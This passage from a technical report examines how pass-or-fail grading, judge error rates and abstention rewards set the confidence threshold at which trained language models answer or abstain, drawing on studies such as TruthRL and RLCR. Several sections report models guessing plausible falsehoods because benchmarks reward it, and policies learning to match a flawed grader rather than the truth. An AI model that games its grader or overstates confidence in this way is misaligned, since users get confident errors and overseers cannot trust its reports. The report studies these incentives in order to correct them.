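- **A stricter prompt.** The method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, where the prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 240.

Li designed the method for monitoring a finished product, and a training run would need two additions. First, a developer should also compute H and F on the anchors, because the average scores Li tracks can stay level while verdicts near the cut change. Second, the developer needs fresh labels on the current policy's outputs, because fixed anchors cannot reveal a decline like the one Zhou and colleagues found, in which the same judge fails on new kinds of mistake. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on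 the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A developer who wants to correct a problem during the run would have to measure them more often.

### Re-setting the cut during a run

When the acceptance rate drifts, a tempting correction is to move the cut until the rate returns to its old value. Whether this helps depends on what caused the drift. The table continues the opening example, with both kinds of error equally costly, and gives the share of all responses that the judge gets wrong. The calculations are again the reference's own:

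| What changed | No correction | Acceptance rate restored to 50% | Best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut fell to about 0.42 | 23.9% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Bad responses score 0.57 higher | 32.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| The base rate rose to 68% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 19.9% |

If the judge's cut has fallen, moving it back repairs all the damage. If bad responses have become harder to spot, no cut helps much, and the developer needs a better judge. If the policy has improved, restoring the old acceptance rate makes matters worse, because it raises the cut to 1.07 when the best position is now 0.24. Always keeping the top half of responses causes the same problem. The best cut for GRPO also falls as the policy improves, though it differs from the cut that minimizes errors.

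Choosing a new cut may not take many labels. Dong and colleagues shifted five models toward acting on each of five benchmarks, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 cases. When they instead used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and size of the shift, only one case got worse. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word worked as well as changing the model's internal activations, so a developer who can read a judge's probabilities can move the cut instead. Fifty labels are enough to correct a large error of this kind but too few to track small changes in H and F.

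The tests above used finished models. Evidence from reinforcement learning runs is scarce, and the closest example adjusts the training updates rather than the threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker to a small language model for a second opinion. The method uses these second opinions to keep a running estimate of how many correct answers the checker rejects, and corrects the updates accordingly. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, this raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real verifiers the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Because the method rechecks only rejected answers, it would not detect a rise in false positives.

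## Pass-or-fail grading and the choice to answer or abstain

In the cases so far, a developer or a judge applied the threshold to a finished response. A policy that can reply "I don't know" also has its own threshold, the confidence above which it answers instead of abstaining. Developers rarely set this threshold directly. It depends on how the grader scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

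### How the payoffs set the policy's cut

Suppose the policy's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, then answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 0. The policy therefore does better on average by guessing whenever p is above zero.

Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering then earns on average

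p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the penalty sets the threshold at t. This is the earlier payoff rule for calibrated probabilities, with a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and a gain of 1 for a right one.

| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
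| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Scoring an abstention t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0 gives the same threshold. So does scoring them 0, 1 − t and −t, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does. At t = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. The paper cautions that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

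### The argument about benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

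Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade pass or fail. Developers choose models and methods by these scores, and so keep favoring the ones that guess. Better models do not remove the problem, because some questions have no available answer, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Kalai and colleagues propose stating t and the penalty in the prompt of existing benchmarks. (Their paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

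The later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 1 for each wrong answer and the scoring applied it, the same method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who compared methods by accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced errors.

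The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the error-reducing method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which method scores best, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show that benchmark scores made the models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real prompts, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining provides no category for hedged answers.

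### Whether a stated threshold moves the cut

One reply to the proposal is that many models do not follow a threshold in the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the rate had little room to rise. A developer who looked only at the abstention rate could think a model was responding to the payoffs when it was responding to the wording.

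The models' uncertainty about their own answers does not fully explain this. Moon also told each model the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer under different thresholds. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but their abstention rates on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points.

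A developer can measure the confidence threshold a model actually uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates it as the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The developer can also apply a threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled examples to calibrate the probability of "yes", and released the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded a threshold t. This released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, the method could score worse than never answering.

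These results count against relying on the prompt alone. They leave open what happens when the same payoffs become the training reward.

### Three rewards instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on factual questions, using a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers.

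In GRPO, the two-valued reward produces no update when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. If the group also contains a right answer, abstentions and wrong answers receive the same negative advantage. The two-valued reward can therefore discourage abstaining but never encourage it. With a three-valued reward, abstentions receive a positive advantage when the other responses are wrong and a negative one when they are right.

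Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so if abstaining earns a, the cut should be at p = (1 + a)/2. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents to consult. The cuts and some of the percentages were calculated for this report.

| Reward for abstaining | Intended cut | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
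|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with its reward, as the theory predicts. The table also gives a rough check on the thresholds, assuming that each policy gave the same answers as the one above it, apart from those it withheld. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers lost were right. That fits the 50% to 75% expected if the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.75. The step from −1 to −0.5 also fits, with 17% right against a predicted 0% to 25%, but the step from −0.5 to 0 doesn't, with 13% right against a predicted 25% to 50%.

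Wei and colleagues' conclusion that 0 is the best reward for abstaining depends on their scoring each policy as right answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If the score counted each abstention as +0.5, the policy trained with a +0.5 reward for abstaining would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

Changing from two values to three had a larger effect without retrieved documents. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5%, and its right answers from 36.7% to 31.0%.

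### One policy for many thresholds

A fixed penalty trains a model to answer or abstain at a single threshold. To let users choose the threshold, a developer can vary t during training and state its value in the prompt. An earlier method called ERT did this, but its error rates barely changed with the stated value. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

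Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. After division by the group's standard deviation, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Without the division, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 at a penalty of 1, and +6.75 and −2.25 at a penalty of 9. With the division, the size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which He and colleagues found to be rare. Such groups may explain why changing the abstention reward still worked for Wei and colleagues, whose policies each had to learn only one setting.

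He and colleagues removed the division. Penalties near t = 1 then dominated the updates, so He and colleagues also gradually scaled down the rewards at high t, which leaves the cut unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 math and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Results for ERT and TruthRL barely changed. The new policy responds to the target, but its accuracy at the highest setting is still short of the 90% target.

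Training can also push a policy into abstaining on nearly everything. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. The model initially answered 70.1% of them correctly. If it treated all problems alike, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the policy ended up answering at most 3% of problems. A policy that estimated its confidence separately for each problem would probably have kept answering those it nearly always solved.

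In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, the policy kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that accuracy can rise fast enough during training to make answering worthwhile before the policy comes to mostly abstain. They tested this on a logic task but did not run the same control on the math problems.

A learned threshold can also be fragile. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. After training at four thresholds, it answered more questions at more lenient thresholds, as intended. In both versions, however, adding a line that asked for a short reply raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 from 5% or less to about 93%.

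### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead have the policy always answer and state its confidence, and let whoever uses the answer set the threshold. This separates the estimate from the payoffs, as Gans recommends for scorers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using a method called RLCR. If c is the stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

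For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, which gives an average reward of p². The policy therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Not every strictly proper scoring rule works here. With the log score, the average reward for an honest answer is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. On such questions, the policy would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

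Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several documents, some of which they had removed. In the results, a lower expected calibration error means more accurate confidence:

| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Document questions | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
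| Math | Right or wrong only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other question sets, the model trained on document questions still had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model given ordinary training. In math, a separate classifier trained to predict correctness matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78.

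Good calibration also doesn't guarantee many confident answers. An area of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 under the equal-spread normal model. If the document-question confidences were perfectly calibrated, a cutoff of 0.75 would release about 23% of answers, and a cutoff of 0.9 only about 1%.

### What an imperfect grader does to the cut

All these rewards depend on the grader recognizing right answers. Suppose it passes a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, at random. A pass earns 1, a failure costs t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then passes with probability

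pH + (1 − p)F = F + p(H − F)

Answering pays when this probability exceeds t. If H is greater than F, the policy's cut is therefore

p > (t − F)/(H − F)

Take the lenient judge from the section on noisy verifiers, which has an H of 83.8% and an F of 33.6%. With t at 0.5, the cut is (0.5 − 0.336)/0.502, or about 0.33. The penalty tells the policy to answer when it is at least 50% sure, but the judge's errors make answering worthwhile at 33%. The same formula gives these cuts for all three verifiers in that section:

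| Grader | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (H 89.6%, F 0%) | 0.56 | 0.84 | Never answer |
| Strict reward model (H 60.8%, F 2.0%) | 0.82 | Never answer | Never answer |
| Lenient judge (H 83.8%, F 33.6%) | 0.33 | 0.82 | Never answer |

When t is above H, even an answer that is certain to be right loses on average, and when t is below F, even one that is certain to be wrong gains on average. High thresholds are especially sensitive to false negatives. At t = 0.9, it takes nine percentage points of false positives to offset one point of false negatives.

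Wei and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they replaced their language model judge with a rule-based verifier. The policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They do not report the verifier's H, but an H below 50% would make abstaining the best choice on every question. A much smaller error could also have started the collapse. Before training, about 53% of the answers the model gave were right, so with no false positives, an H below about 95% would have made the average answer worth less than an abstention.

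Graders can also misread abstentions. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, 38% of the replies that a language model grader counted as abstentions did not state the abstention in their first sentence. If a grader marked 38% of abstentions as wrong answers and made no other errors, a t of 0.75 would produce a cut of about 0.47.

A developer who knows H and F can compensate by changing the penalty. For a cut of 0.75 with the rule-based checker, t should be 0.75 × 0.896, or about 0.67, which means a penalty of about 2 instead of 3. The developer would have to repeat the calculation as training changes the error rates.

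With RLCR, the same errors distort the stated confidence, because the policy learns to predict whether the grader will pass an answer. Under the lenient judge, it would learn to state 34% for an answer that is certainly wrong and 84% for one that is certainly right. The developer can convert a stated confidence c into a confidence that the answer is right with (c − F)/(H − F), without retraining the policy.
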